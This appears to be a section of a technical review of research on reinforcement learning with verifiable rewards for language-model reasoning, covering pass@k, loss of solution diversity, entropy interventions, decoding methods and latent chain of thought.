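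Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning chains for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although the AIME sample is tiny. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed a similar crossover.

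Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned the trained model's chains enough probability that it could have generated them itself. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find, but doesn't add fundamentally new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's chains, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve.

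Tests on newer models show a similar pattern, but with smaller gaps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, describes a version of Qwen3-14B that gained 2.1 points at pass@1 but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at pass@64. On 120 AIME problems, a trained version of Qwen3-4B led its base model by more than eight points at *k* = 64 but was level with it at *k* = 256.

### Problems gained and problems lost

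An unchanged or lower pass@k can hide gains because it counts only the total. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training and finds that the model learned to solve some new ones but increasingly lost the ability to solve others, which offset the gains. When the researchers restricted updates to problems on which none of eight sampled attempts had succeeded, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Further training on easier problems could only make existing successes more reliable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly distinguishes easy questions, which benefit from concentration, from questions at the edge of a model's ability, where it needs to keep its alternatives. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports little or no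 gain in pass@256 from ordinary RLVR, but a clear gain from a curriculum built around the edge of the model's ability.

Whether reinforcement learning narrows the search also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through its initial training, either directly or after training it on worked solutions. Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After training on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper suggests that the worked solutions, which covered the same questions, had left little to discover.

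In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the model became able to solve a wider range of problems, then a long "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. If this order is typical, studies can disagree because they examine models at different points in training.

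### How the prompt distorts the comparison

A model may also fail before training because the prompt keeps it from reasoning at length. Training can then appear to create an ability the model would have shown with a different prompt. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) tested this in *Steepest Paths First* by comparing two prompt templates on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had already learned to write long chains. One template suppressed the model's reasoning by inserting an empty block in its place. The other let the model reason as usual, with the token limit raised from about 8,000 to about 16,000.

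They measured pass@k on 250 of the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. They also chose 50 problems that the untrained model had missed in 64 attempts with its reasoning suppressed. For each, they drew 192 new answers and had a judge model check whether any correct answer had sound reasoning behind it. The trained model had gone through 100 steps of reinforcement learning with reasoning suppressed.

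| Model and template | pass@1 | pass@256 | Hard problems solved with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, reasoning suppressed | 25.8% | 89.6% | 16% |
| After training, reasoning suppressed | 62.9% | 92.8% | 52% |
| Before training, reasoning allowed | 61.4% | 92.8% | 50% |
| After training, reasoning allowed | 68.6% | 93.2% | 60% |

With reasoning suppressed, training seems to more than triple the number of hard problems the model can solve properly. But the untrained model does almost as well when it is allowed to reason. When both models use the second template, they differ by 0.4 points at pass@256. The ten-point difference on the hard problems is five problems out of 50, which could be chance.

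Lin and colleagues use this to reconcile Yue and colleagues' finding with a later study that reported lasting gains at large *k* when a judge checked the reasoning. Such gains are real under the suppressing template but mostly reflect reasoning the model could already do. The template makes training look better than it is, so its effect weakens claims that RLVR extends a model's range more than it weakens Yue and colleagues' finding. Yue and colleagues probably handicapped the base models by giving them the same prompts as the trained ones, without worked examples, yet the base models still did better at large *k*. However, Lin and colleagues found no loss of range in their own model, at least after 100 steps.

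### Counting the solutions that disappear

Pass@k cannot show whether a model has lost some of its ways of solving a problem that it still solves. Zhou and Li's study, from August 2026, measures this in Countdown, a version of make-24 in which the target varies and there are three or four numbers. A program lists every valid solution, so the researchers could calculate exact coverage. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it at successive steps on 150 new puzzles, with 320 answers to each:

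| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training widened the search at first, at least partly because fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format. Between steps 50 and 275, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while coverage fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The paper's text describes the gain in accuracy over those steps as more than fiftyfold, but these figures give a gain of between five and six times. A fiftyfold gain would be consistent with measuring from step 25.

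The final model has slightly higher coverage than the base model and solves more puzzles in 256 attempts, so comparing only these two models would miss the narrowing that happened during training. Some of the coverage was lost without any gain in accuracy, since both fell between steps 150 and 275.

The model lost solutions even to puzzles that it could still solve. On the 58 puzzles that it solved at both step 50 and step 275, average coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. It solved another 33 puzzles at step 50 but not at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each, and it solved no new ones at step 275.

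A second set of models, which other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, changed in the same way. Between steps 25 and 450, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 42.9% and coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

### Starting a solution and finishing it

A solution can disappear because the model no longer starts it, or because the model starts it and then makes mistakes. To separate these, Zhou and Li group solutions into families by their first number and first operation. In the puzzle with 4, 5, 7 and 9, the family "4×" includes both 4×7−(9−5) and 4×9−5−7. The probability of solving a puzzle through a family is then

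P(solve through family) = P(start in family) × P(finish | start in family)

They call the first factor access and the second execution.

They first took valid solutions written by the program and measured how likely the PPO model was to write each token at steps 25 and 275. Tokens up to the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only about a quarter less likely. The largest single drop was on the first number, which suggests the model had changed its choice of opening, not just its wording.

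Next, they added an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" after a neutral restatement of the puzzle, and let the model continue. At step 275, the model completed a solution in the chosen family 21.2% of the time with the opening, compared with 1.8% without it.

That jump overstates the discovery. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because a model given the opening no longer has to choose the solution family and only has to finish the solution. It is more informative to compare the result with the roughly 7% success rate from choosing the remaining steps at random, and with the 11.3% the model achieved at training step 50 when given the same kind of opening. These comparisons show that the model had become better at finishing these solutions, even though it had become less likely to start them.

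This was true even of families that seemed to have vanished. The model had used 28 families at step 50 but never in 320 answers at step 275. When given their openings (the first number and operation), the step-275 model finished 52.9% of its attempts, compared with 47.5% at step 50. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into failed attempts at the 33 lost puzzles, the model completed the corresponding solution 17.6% of the time, so these puzzles were still within its ability once it had an opening.

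Countdown is a weak test of execution because only 6 to 10 tokens of arithmetic remain after the opening. In longer problems, a model has more chances to make mistakes after the opening, and Zhou and Li found that execution becomes a second source of failure.

### Recovering lost openings

If training mainly makes a model stop choosing certain openings, then restoring the earlier preferences should bring solutions back. Zhou and Li tried this on 100 puzzles, with 64 answers each:

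| Change to the step-275 model | pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Blend some weights with those from step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the answers from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Asking the model for variety barely helped. Zhou and Li blended weights only in layers 20 to 28, which increased coverage by more than a third. Accuracy also rose slightly, though that could be chance. Taking half the answers from the earlier model recovered more solutions but greatly lowered accuracy, because that model is usually wrong.

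Another method used the program to find which openings could work, then divided the attempts evenly among them. This raised coverage by 7.7 points over ordinary sampling under the same token limit. It made no clear difference at step 50, when ordinary sampling still produced varied openings. The method requires knowing the workable openings in advance, which is possible in Countdown but rarely elsewhere.

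### Larger models and other training pipelines

Zhou and Li then looked for the same narrowing in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on six mathematics tests. They could not measure exact coverage here, so they measured the entropy of the first calculation in each answer, which is lower when those calculations vary less. RLVR lowered it by 30% in the 7B model and 41% in the 14B model. Yet pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, hardly changed, going from 75.4% to 76.0% at 7B and staying at 77.4% at 14B.

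One GSM8K question asks how many cookies Henry baked last year. This year he planned to bake twice that number, baked 15 more than planned, dropped 5 and has 110 left. One can work backwards from 110 or write an equation for last year's number. The 7B base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, it did so in none of 64 answers, and 53 of them used the same equation. The trained model still got the question right, so someone who needs only the answer loses nothing.

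Some models kept their variety. OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of RLVR, its accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a stronger model's chains, also had varied openings.

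These comparisons cannot show what preserved the variety, because OLMo-3 and the Qwen models differ in data and design as well as in training stages. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found a contrary result, in which the model that had first learned from worked solutions was the one that lost variety. The overlap between the worked solutions and the reinforcement-learning questions may matter more than the number of stages.

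A final experiment, on Countdown, is easier to interpret. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on lists of valid solutions instead of with rewards. Coverage was 47.1% with one solution per training puzzle and 76.6% with eight. One version reached 70.9% coverage with 33.3% accuracy, while the GRPO model had 26.8% coverage and 42.9% accuracy. A 3B model can therefore produce many more solutions than it does after reinforcement learning, though Zhou and Li could train it this way only because a program could supply the solutions.

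### How much of the gain lies in a few tokens

If RLVR mostly changes how often a model follows reasoning paths it could already produce, small interventions in the base model should recover much of the benefit. Two studies from October 2026 tested this prediction.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78% when its answer began with a full stop and line break followed by "Okay". A version of Olmo-3-7B trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

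The researchers found these openings without knowing the right answers. They took the 20 openings that the model was most likely to produce, sampled 16 answers with each, and chose the opening whose answers agreed most with one another. Reinforcement learning had independently raised the probability of the same openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

The effect of starting an answer with "Okay" comes from the model's earlier training data. In the later part of Olmo-3-7B's initial training, 83% of the artificial reasoning examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues retrained the model after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original text. In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have found a cue for reasoning that the model had already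 learned.

On harder problems, the opening of an answer explains less of the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, where reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Starting the base model's answers with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. They then had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely token. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain.

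The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model's 4% came to about 250 tokens per answer, and each of those tokens could affect everything that followed. These choices were also hard to imitate. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only a small share were words such as "Wait". When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

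They also tested whether training merely sharpens the base model's preferences. Sampling that strongly favours answers the base model was already likely to give improved results on MATH-500 by two to four points, but brought no consistent gain on AIME. That rules out this sampling method at the token limit they used, though a different one might do better.

Combining the models also preserved variety. Over 16 answers to a problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over the base model could be. Most of the narrowing is therefore unnecessary for the useful choices that training introduced. As Zhang and colleagues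 note, this doesn't show that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

Lin and colleagues found a similar mixture of old and new in Qwen3-0.6B. Using only the untrained model's answers, they identified the direction of weight change that most affected those answers. Shifting the weights once in that direction, by an amount taken from a trained model, raised accuracy by 13.8 points and made answers about four times longer. Forty steps of reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 26.4 points. So a change that mostly made the model reason at greater length achieved roughly half the gain from reinforcement learning.

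The rest included a better ability to recover from mistakes. Lin and colleagues changed one digit in each of 193 partial solutions and had the models continue. The untrained model reached the right answer 8.8% of the time, and the best weight shift raised this to only 17.9%. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the rate was between 42.9% and 52.6%.

### Can training build a strategy the model lacked?

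It is hard to know whether an ordinary language model's strategy is new, because something like it may have been in the training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented set of rules. Each rule replaces a string of letters with a single letter, such as "dff" with "b", or the reverse. The model saw only chains of these single steps. It then had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and earned a reward if the final letter was right and the steps followed the required format.

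For the harder strings, single steps took too many tokens. The model needed shortcuts, of which the researchers identified two valid kinds:

- A macro combines successive steps. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a".
- A parallel step applies separate rules at once, such as turning "dffae" into "bc".

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. Parallel steps developed later.

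The model probably learned to solve these problems by training on easier ones. RLVR cannot reward a success that never occurs, but the training problems came from the three easier levels, where the model sometimes succeeded from the start. It could then use the shortcuts it found there on longer strings.

Learning from failures also mattered. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful answers and discards the rest. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then stalled. The model tried many shortcuts, most of which broke the rules. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and four succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the shortcut because it was part of a success, while GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because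 it was more common in the failures.

The model also needed practice at chaining steps, which reinforcement learning then compressed into macros. When its initial training contained fewer runs of consecutive reductions, macros hardly developed, even if the total number of reductions was about the same as in a version where they did.

In a repeat of the experiment, Qwen3-4B had to simplify logic circuits. It was first trained to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that were short enough for this method, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro. In 7 of 9 circuits, the model also correctly applied a simplification that training had never required.

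This result contradicts the strong claim that RLVR can only reweight complete solutions that the starting model would produce with enough attempts. However, the tasks made new solutions easier to discover. A strict token limit made the familiar method fail, shortcuts existed, and easier problems allowed the model to find them. The starting model could already perform the component steps but could not fit them within the limit. Competition mathematics may offer fewer such shortcuts, or models may need longer training to find them.

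### Which narrowing is established

The best-supported claim is that RLVR can make a model use fewer methods on problems it still solves. Zhou and Li could count the missing solutions at 3 billion parameters. The evidence at 4, 7 and 14 billion is less direct, because it comes from the variety of openings and first calculations. All of these are Qwen models, and OLMo-3 at 7 billion largely avoided the loss, so the narrowing depends on how developers train a model.

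Evidence that RLVR reduces the number of problems a model can solve is weaker. Yue and colleagues found losses in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but several later comparisons found that trained and untrained models solved about the same number of problems when given 64 or 256 attempts at each. Training that concentrates on problems near the edge of a model's ability can increase the number it solves. Almost the only public evidence from much larger models is Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter run, in which the range of problems the model could solve first widened and then stayed about the same. It is unknown whether that model came to use fewer different solutions to each problem.

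Reinforcement learning can produce new strategies, at least in a small purpose-built model and in Qwen3-4B, when the model can already perform the component steps and sometimes succeeds on easier problems. In ordinary mathematics, much of the early gain comes from using existing abilities more often. A single training run can both produce new strategies and reinforce existing ones, while still discarding an opening that worked, such as 4×9.

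## Can lost breadth be restored, and does accuracy improve?

Zhou and Li recovered some lost Countdown solutions by blending in weights from an earlier training step. Other researchers have changed how they reward models, how the models choose tokens, or whether the models write out their reasoning. Most of these methods raise accuracy, but the evidence that they restore breadth is weaker.

### Why exploration can help without new paths

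If RLVR mostly reinforces paths a model could already take, it is puzzling that more exploration should help. *Consistency Is Not Always Correct*, a theory paper from November 2025, explains this by distinguishing easy steps from hard ones. It treats reasoning as a walk through a tree. An easy step, such as simplifying a fraction, is one the model takes often, and a hard step, such as noticing a symmetry, is one it rarely takes. Training adds no branches to this tree and only changes how often the model follows each one. Rewards favour the easy steps, which solve most problems, so training makes the model even less likely to take hard steps that a few problems need.

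Suppose a routine step solves 90% of problems and the other 10% need a symmetry argument. Before training, the model takes the routine step 95% of the time and tries symmetry 5% of the time, whatever the problem. Training raises the routine step to 99.9%. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 86% to 90%, but the chance of solving a symmetry problem within 64 attempts falls from 96% to 6%. Exploration helps here by preserving a rare step that the model could already take before training.

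In the example, keeping symmetry at 5% on every problem lowers accuracy by four points. To improve both pass@1 and pass@k, a method has to make the model try symmetry more often on the problems that need it. The theory paper recommends leaving easy problems out of training and penalising the model for moving far from its starting probabilities. The first suggestion fits the earlier finding that pass@256 rose when researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts.

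### Why an entropy bonus can reward noise

The simplest change to training adds a bonus for entropy:

objective = average reward + *b* × average token entropy

where *b* sets the size of the bonus. The trouble is that the bonus rewards uncertainty wherever it occurs. Suppose a chain contains 1,000 arithmetic tokens, each with only one right value, and the model moves 0.1% of its probability at each of them to a wrong value. This adds about 7.9 to the chain's total entropy, as much as eleven even choices between 4×7 and 4×9. It also cuts the chance of getting all 1,000 tokens right to 37%. The reward for correct answers discourages such errors, so the outcome depends heavily on *b*.

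Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, tested a bonus of this kind on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model averaged 44.5% accuracy on six mathematics tests with the bonus and 44.2% with plain GRPO. When they almost removed the clipping limits on each update, the bonus drove entropy up rapidly, but accuracy still ended about a percentage point above GRPO's. Jin and colleagues had more success with a term that held entropy near its starting level, so the problem may be uncontrolled bonuses more than bonuses in general.

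Giving larger rewards to high-entropy tokens can backfire. Hao and colleagues found that two methods that do this, including GTPO, made entropy collapse faster once it had begun to fall. Updates at high-entropy tokens change entropy the most, so strengthening those updates speeds up any rise or fall already under way.

### Weighting tokens by their effect on entropy

Hao and colleagues therefore estimate how much each token's update will change entropy. Leaving aside clipping and a correction for the model's earlier probabilities, their estimate is

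change ∝ −*A* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (log *p* + *H*)

where *p* is the token's probability, *H* is the entropy at that point, and *A* is the advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below.

Suppose that after "4×" the model writes "7" 90% of the time and "9" 10% of the time, so *H* is 0.325. With an advantage of 1, the estimated change in entropy is −0.02 for "7" and +0.18 for "9". Rewarding the common "7" lowers entropy slightly, while rewarding the rare "9" raises it by much more, and penalties have the opposite effects.

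Their method, STEER, then multiplies each token's update by a weight:

weight = exp(−*α* × |change| / largest |change| in the batch)

STEER uses a value of *α* that gives weights from 0.7 to 1. If the entropy change for "9" were the largest in the batch, its update would get a weight of 0.70, while the update for "7" would get 0.96. STEER would therefore weaken the reward for the rare opening more than the reward for the common one. It steadies entropy by slowing large changes in either direction, rather than encouraging exploration.

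STEER raised average accuracy on the six tests to 48.6%, against 46.4% for the best of the other methods. On Qwen2.5-14B, it scored 45.2% and GRPO 42.9%. Of the methods compared, it also solved the largest share of AIME problems within 256, 512 and 1,024 attempts. The entropy estimate had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the actual changes, though an earlier estimate had almost none.

### Rewarding correct but uncertain answers

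A method called UCAS comes closer to rewarding exploration directly. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR*, built it on DAPO, a version of GRPO that already includes the looser clipping limit of 28%. It works as follows:

1. Sample 16 answers to a question and compute each answer's advantage.
2. Measure the model's confidence in each answer by how far its next-token probabilities are, on average, from an even spread over the vocabulary.
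3. Express that confidence as *C*, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average.
4. Multiply the advantage by exp(−0.25*C*) if the answer is right, or by exp(0.25*C*) if it is wrong.
5. Subtract up to 0.01 from the advantage at each token, with the largest deductions where the chosen token had the highest raw score. A right answer's advantage cannot fall below zero.

The reward for a correct answer is multiplied by 1.28 if its confidence is one standard deviation below average, and by 0.78 if it is one standard deviation above. For wrong answers the factors swap, so confident mistakes get the larger penalty. The method also increases the reward for lucky guesses, because they too are correct and uncertain, and a program that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish them from good ideas.

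Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 54.7% with UCAS and 48.2% with DAPO. On AIME 2024, the scores were 40.6% and 28.1%. Xie and colleagues also measured pass@k on problems from the AMC, an easier American competition:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | DAPO | UCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.1% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| 16 | 80.7% | 86.6% | 90.1% |
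| 64 | 88.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

On the 83 AMC problems, UCAS solved more than DAPO at every number of attempts. It kept its lead over the base model at 64 attempts, by which point DAPO's lead over the base model had almost disappeared. But UCAS's lead over DAPO narrowed slightly, from 5.2 points at four attempts to 4.1 at 64, or three or four problems. On MATH-500, it shrank from 2.2 points at four attempts to 0.6 at 16. If UCAS mainly added variety, one would expect its lead to grow with more attempts, although scores this high leave little room for that.

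The gain in accuracy is therefore clearer than the gain in breadth. Even the accuracy gain may not carry over to long reasoning, because training limited answers to 3,072 tokens and the models had only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### Drawing on earlier layers

A developer can also change how the model picks tokens without changing its weights. Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied answers, but Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* that it no longer helps some newer models. For QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 improved the chance of solving a problem within several attempts. For MiMo-7B-RL and the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3, it made little difference or hurt. Tan and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, but QwQ-32B was also trained that way, so the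 amount or type of training must matter too.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output sets the next-token probabilities. Tan and colleagues converted earlier layers' outputs into probabilities as well and found much higher entropy there. Their method, latent exploration decoding, uses this in five steps:

1. Compute next-token probabilities from each of the last several layers.
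2. Keep only the tokens that the final layer ranks highest.
3. Starting with the final layer, add in the probabilities from one earlier layer at a time, rescaling each mixture to total 1.
4. Choose the mixture with the highest entropy.
5. Sample from that mixture when the final layer's confidence is low, and from the final layer's own probabilities when it is high.

Suppose that after "4×" the final layer gives "7" a probability of 90% and "9" 10%. An earlier layer gives "7" 20%, "9" 30%, and the rest to other tokens. Adding the two layers' probabilities for "7" and "9" gives 1.1 and 0.4, which rescale to 73% and 27%. The mixture makes 4×9 a serious option again while still excluding tokens that the final layer ranks low. The method applies only to the reasoning, since the written answer should follow the reasoning's conclusion.

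| Model | pass@1, ordinary → latent exploration | pass@16, ordinary → latent exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78.2% → 79.3% | 89.2% → 89.9% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 70.2% → 70.8% | 86.2% → 86.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 83.7% → 83.9% | 90.9% → 92.5% |

Averaged over six tests in mathematics, science and programming, pass@1 and pass@16 improved for all three models. The average gains were 0.67 points at pass@1 and 0.92 at pass@16, and reasoning chains grew by less than 1%. The largest gain at pass@16 was on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3-30B rose from 86.4% to 91.9%. Those questions are multiple choice, so more varied guessing can raise pass@16 even if the reasoning is no better. Guessing is less likely to explain the programming gains, which were between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

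It was important to limit the mixture to low-confidence tokens. When Tan and colleagues applied it at every reasoning token in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, pass@1 fell to 64.6% and pass@16 to 83.2%. Another variant, which rescaled the earlier layers' outputs before converting them, raised pass@16 to 90.7% but lowered pass@1 to 78.0%, slightly below ordinary sampling. This is the same trade-off as in the symmetry example.

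The method can also generate the attempts that a model learns from during reinforcement learning. In a test with GRPO, a model trained this way scored 43.1% with ordinary sampling, compared with 42.0% for one trained on ordinary attempts. This suggests that training with the method has a small benefit that remains even when the model samples ordinarily.

### Choosing how each step begins

Neural Chain-of-Thought Search (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes less often, at the start of each reasoning step. In a pilot test, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the first token of each step, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rest. The larger model supplied only 2.9% of the tokens, yet average accuracy rose by 6.2%. The tokens it chose most often were "So", "Wait" and "Let", which suggests that it mostly guided the reasoning without supplying facts.

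Ling and colleagues conclude that small models are limited by poor planning. The pilot supports this, but the evidence would be stronger with a comparison where the larger model wrote 2.9% of the tokens at other places in the chain.

The full method replaces the larger model with two small scoring functions. A program pauses the model at each blank line, which marks the end of a step, and tries out a short list of words that could begin the next one. Each word gets a score:

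score = potential + *λ* × progress

Potential is an estimate of how strongly a larger model would favour the word. Progress is an estimate of how much of the solution would be complete after it, and *λ* is the weight given to progress. The program converts the scores into probabilities, samples a word, and lets the model continue. Unlike a penalty on thought switching, this method can encourage "Alternatively" at one point and discourage it at another.

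On four tests of mathematics, science and common sense, the method raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 4.0 points and shortened its chains by 22%. The 7B version gained 3.5 points, and its chains shortened by a similar proportion. Variety alone did harm, since choosing the opening words at random lowered accuracy by 3.0 and 4.3 points.

Part of the gain may come from more chains finishing before the 4,096-token cutoff in these tests. On OlympiadBench, a harder test where the original chains averaged 8,765 tokens, the search halved their length but raised accuracy only from 51.3% to 52.2%. Without the progress score, accuracy was 53.0% and the chains were longer. These results measure accuracy and length, not pass@k, and a method that steers a model towards short, promising paths could as easily reduce breadth as restore it.

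### Replacing written steps with vectors

A more radical approach is latent chain of thought, in which the model passes a vector (a long list of numbers) from one step to the next instead of choosing a token, and writes only the answer. After "4×", the vector can carry some information about both "7" and "9", so the model doesn't have to commit to one of them as it would in a written chain.

The usual training method, Coconut, begins with written solutions. It replaces the first step with a vector and trains the model to write the remaining steps, then replaces the first two, and continues until no written steps remain. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set out to explain these published results:

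| Test | Written chain | Latent chain | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 42.9% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| ProsQA (logic questions that need planning) | 77.5% | 97.0% | 76.7% |

Their theorems, from February 2026, trace the difference to certainty, measured by *I*, the probability of the most likely next step. With two valid options, the distance from an even choice is

*D* = −½ log(4*I*(1 − *I*))

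and the gap between the two options' raw scores is log(*I*/(1 − *I*)). At *I* = 0.6, *D* is only 0.02, so both options stay open, but the gap is 0.4 and a small disturbance can reverse the choice. At *I* = 0.99, the gap is 4.6, which makes the choice much more stable, but *D* rises to 1.61. A single level of certainty cannot give both the widest exploration and the most reliable execution.

The paper's general formula, for any number of options, sets the minimum distance too high. With ten options, one at 50% and the others equal, the distance is 0.37, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.51. The formula is correct for a related distance that swaps the roles of the two distributions. The trade-off still holds after the correction, because the true minimum also rises as *I* moves towards 1.

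Written chains execute reliably in this theory because choosing a token removes small errors. Once the model has written "28", the next step reads exactly 28, however close the decision was. A latent chain passes its errors on. If each step multiplies the existing error by *L* and adds fresh noise, the average squared error after *M* steps is

error = noise × (1 − *L*^(2*M*)) / (1 − *L*²)

With *L* at 1.1, the accumulated noise reaches about 10 times the single-step noise after six steps and over 65,000 times after 50. With *L* at 0.9, it never exceeds about 5.3 times the single-step noise. Latent reasoning therefore becomes unreliable over long chains only if its steps fail to shrink earlier errors.

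Zou and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, using six latent steps. As they added noise, the written chain's accuracy held steady up to a threshold and then fell sharply, while the latent chain's accuracy fell from the start. The latent chain lost less accuracy on ProsQA, a planning task, than on GSM8K, an arithmetic task, as expected if planning tolerates small errors better than arithmetic does.

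### Do the theorems fit models trained by RLVR?

The result that written chains explore poorly assumes that the model puts almost all its probability on one option at each step. Zou and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to supervised training on fixed solutions. RLVR instead trains a model on its own varied attempts. Entropy collapse can bring such a model closer to meeting the assumption, and most of its tokens are already nearly certain. But the assumption fails at forking tokens, where a change of approach is most likely.

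The theorems also measure exploration one step at a time, but a model trained by RLVR can explore across steps by writing a failed attempt, going back and trying something else. By the theorems' measure, the hypothetical puzzle-solver that always writes the same chain, in which it tries three openings, does not explore at all. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that sampling many chains adds exploration, but they analyze only a single chain.

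The reliability result covers only disturbances too small to change the most likely token. If the model always picks that token, such disturbances by definition cannot make a written chain go wrong. But reasoning models usually sample, and a wrong digit stays in the text once they have written it. Lin and colleagues' test with altered digits showed that reinforcement learning can make a model recover from such errors more often. The theorems don't cover this kind of recovery, which matters a great deal in a chain of thousands of tokens.

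## When does trying many approaches beat following one in depth?

A model that can recover from its own mistakes may gain more from continuing one chain than from starting several. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right with probability 0.8. If it can't correct a wrong step, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Three independent attempts take 30 steps in all, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)³, or about 29%.

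Now suppose the model writes one chain, notices each error immediately, and can try each step up to three times. The probability that all three tries at a step fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the chain succeeds (1 − 0.2³)¹⁰ of the time, or about 92%. Its maximum length is also 30 steps, though it uses only about 12 on average. Matching that success rate with separate attempts would take 23 attempts, or 230 steps.

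The checking chain does better because an error sets it back only one step, while an error in a separate attempt ruins the whole attempt. The advantage disappears if the checks miss too many errors. If they catch only half, each step ends up right 88.8% of the time and the whole chain about 30% of the time, which is about the same as for three separate attempts.

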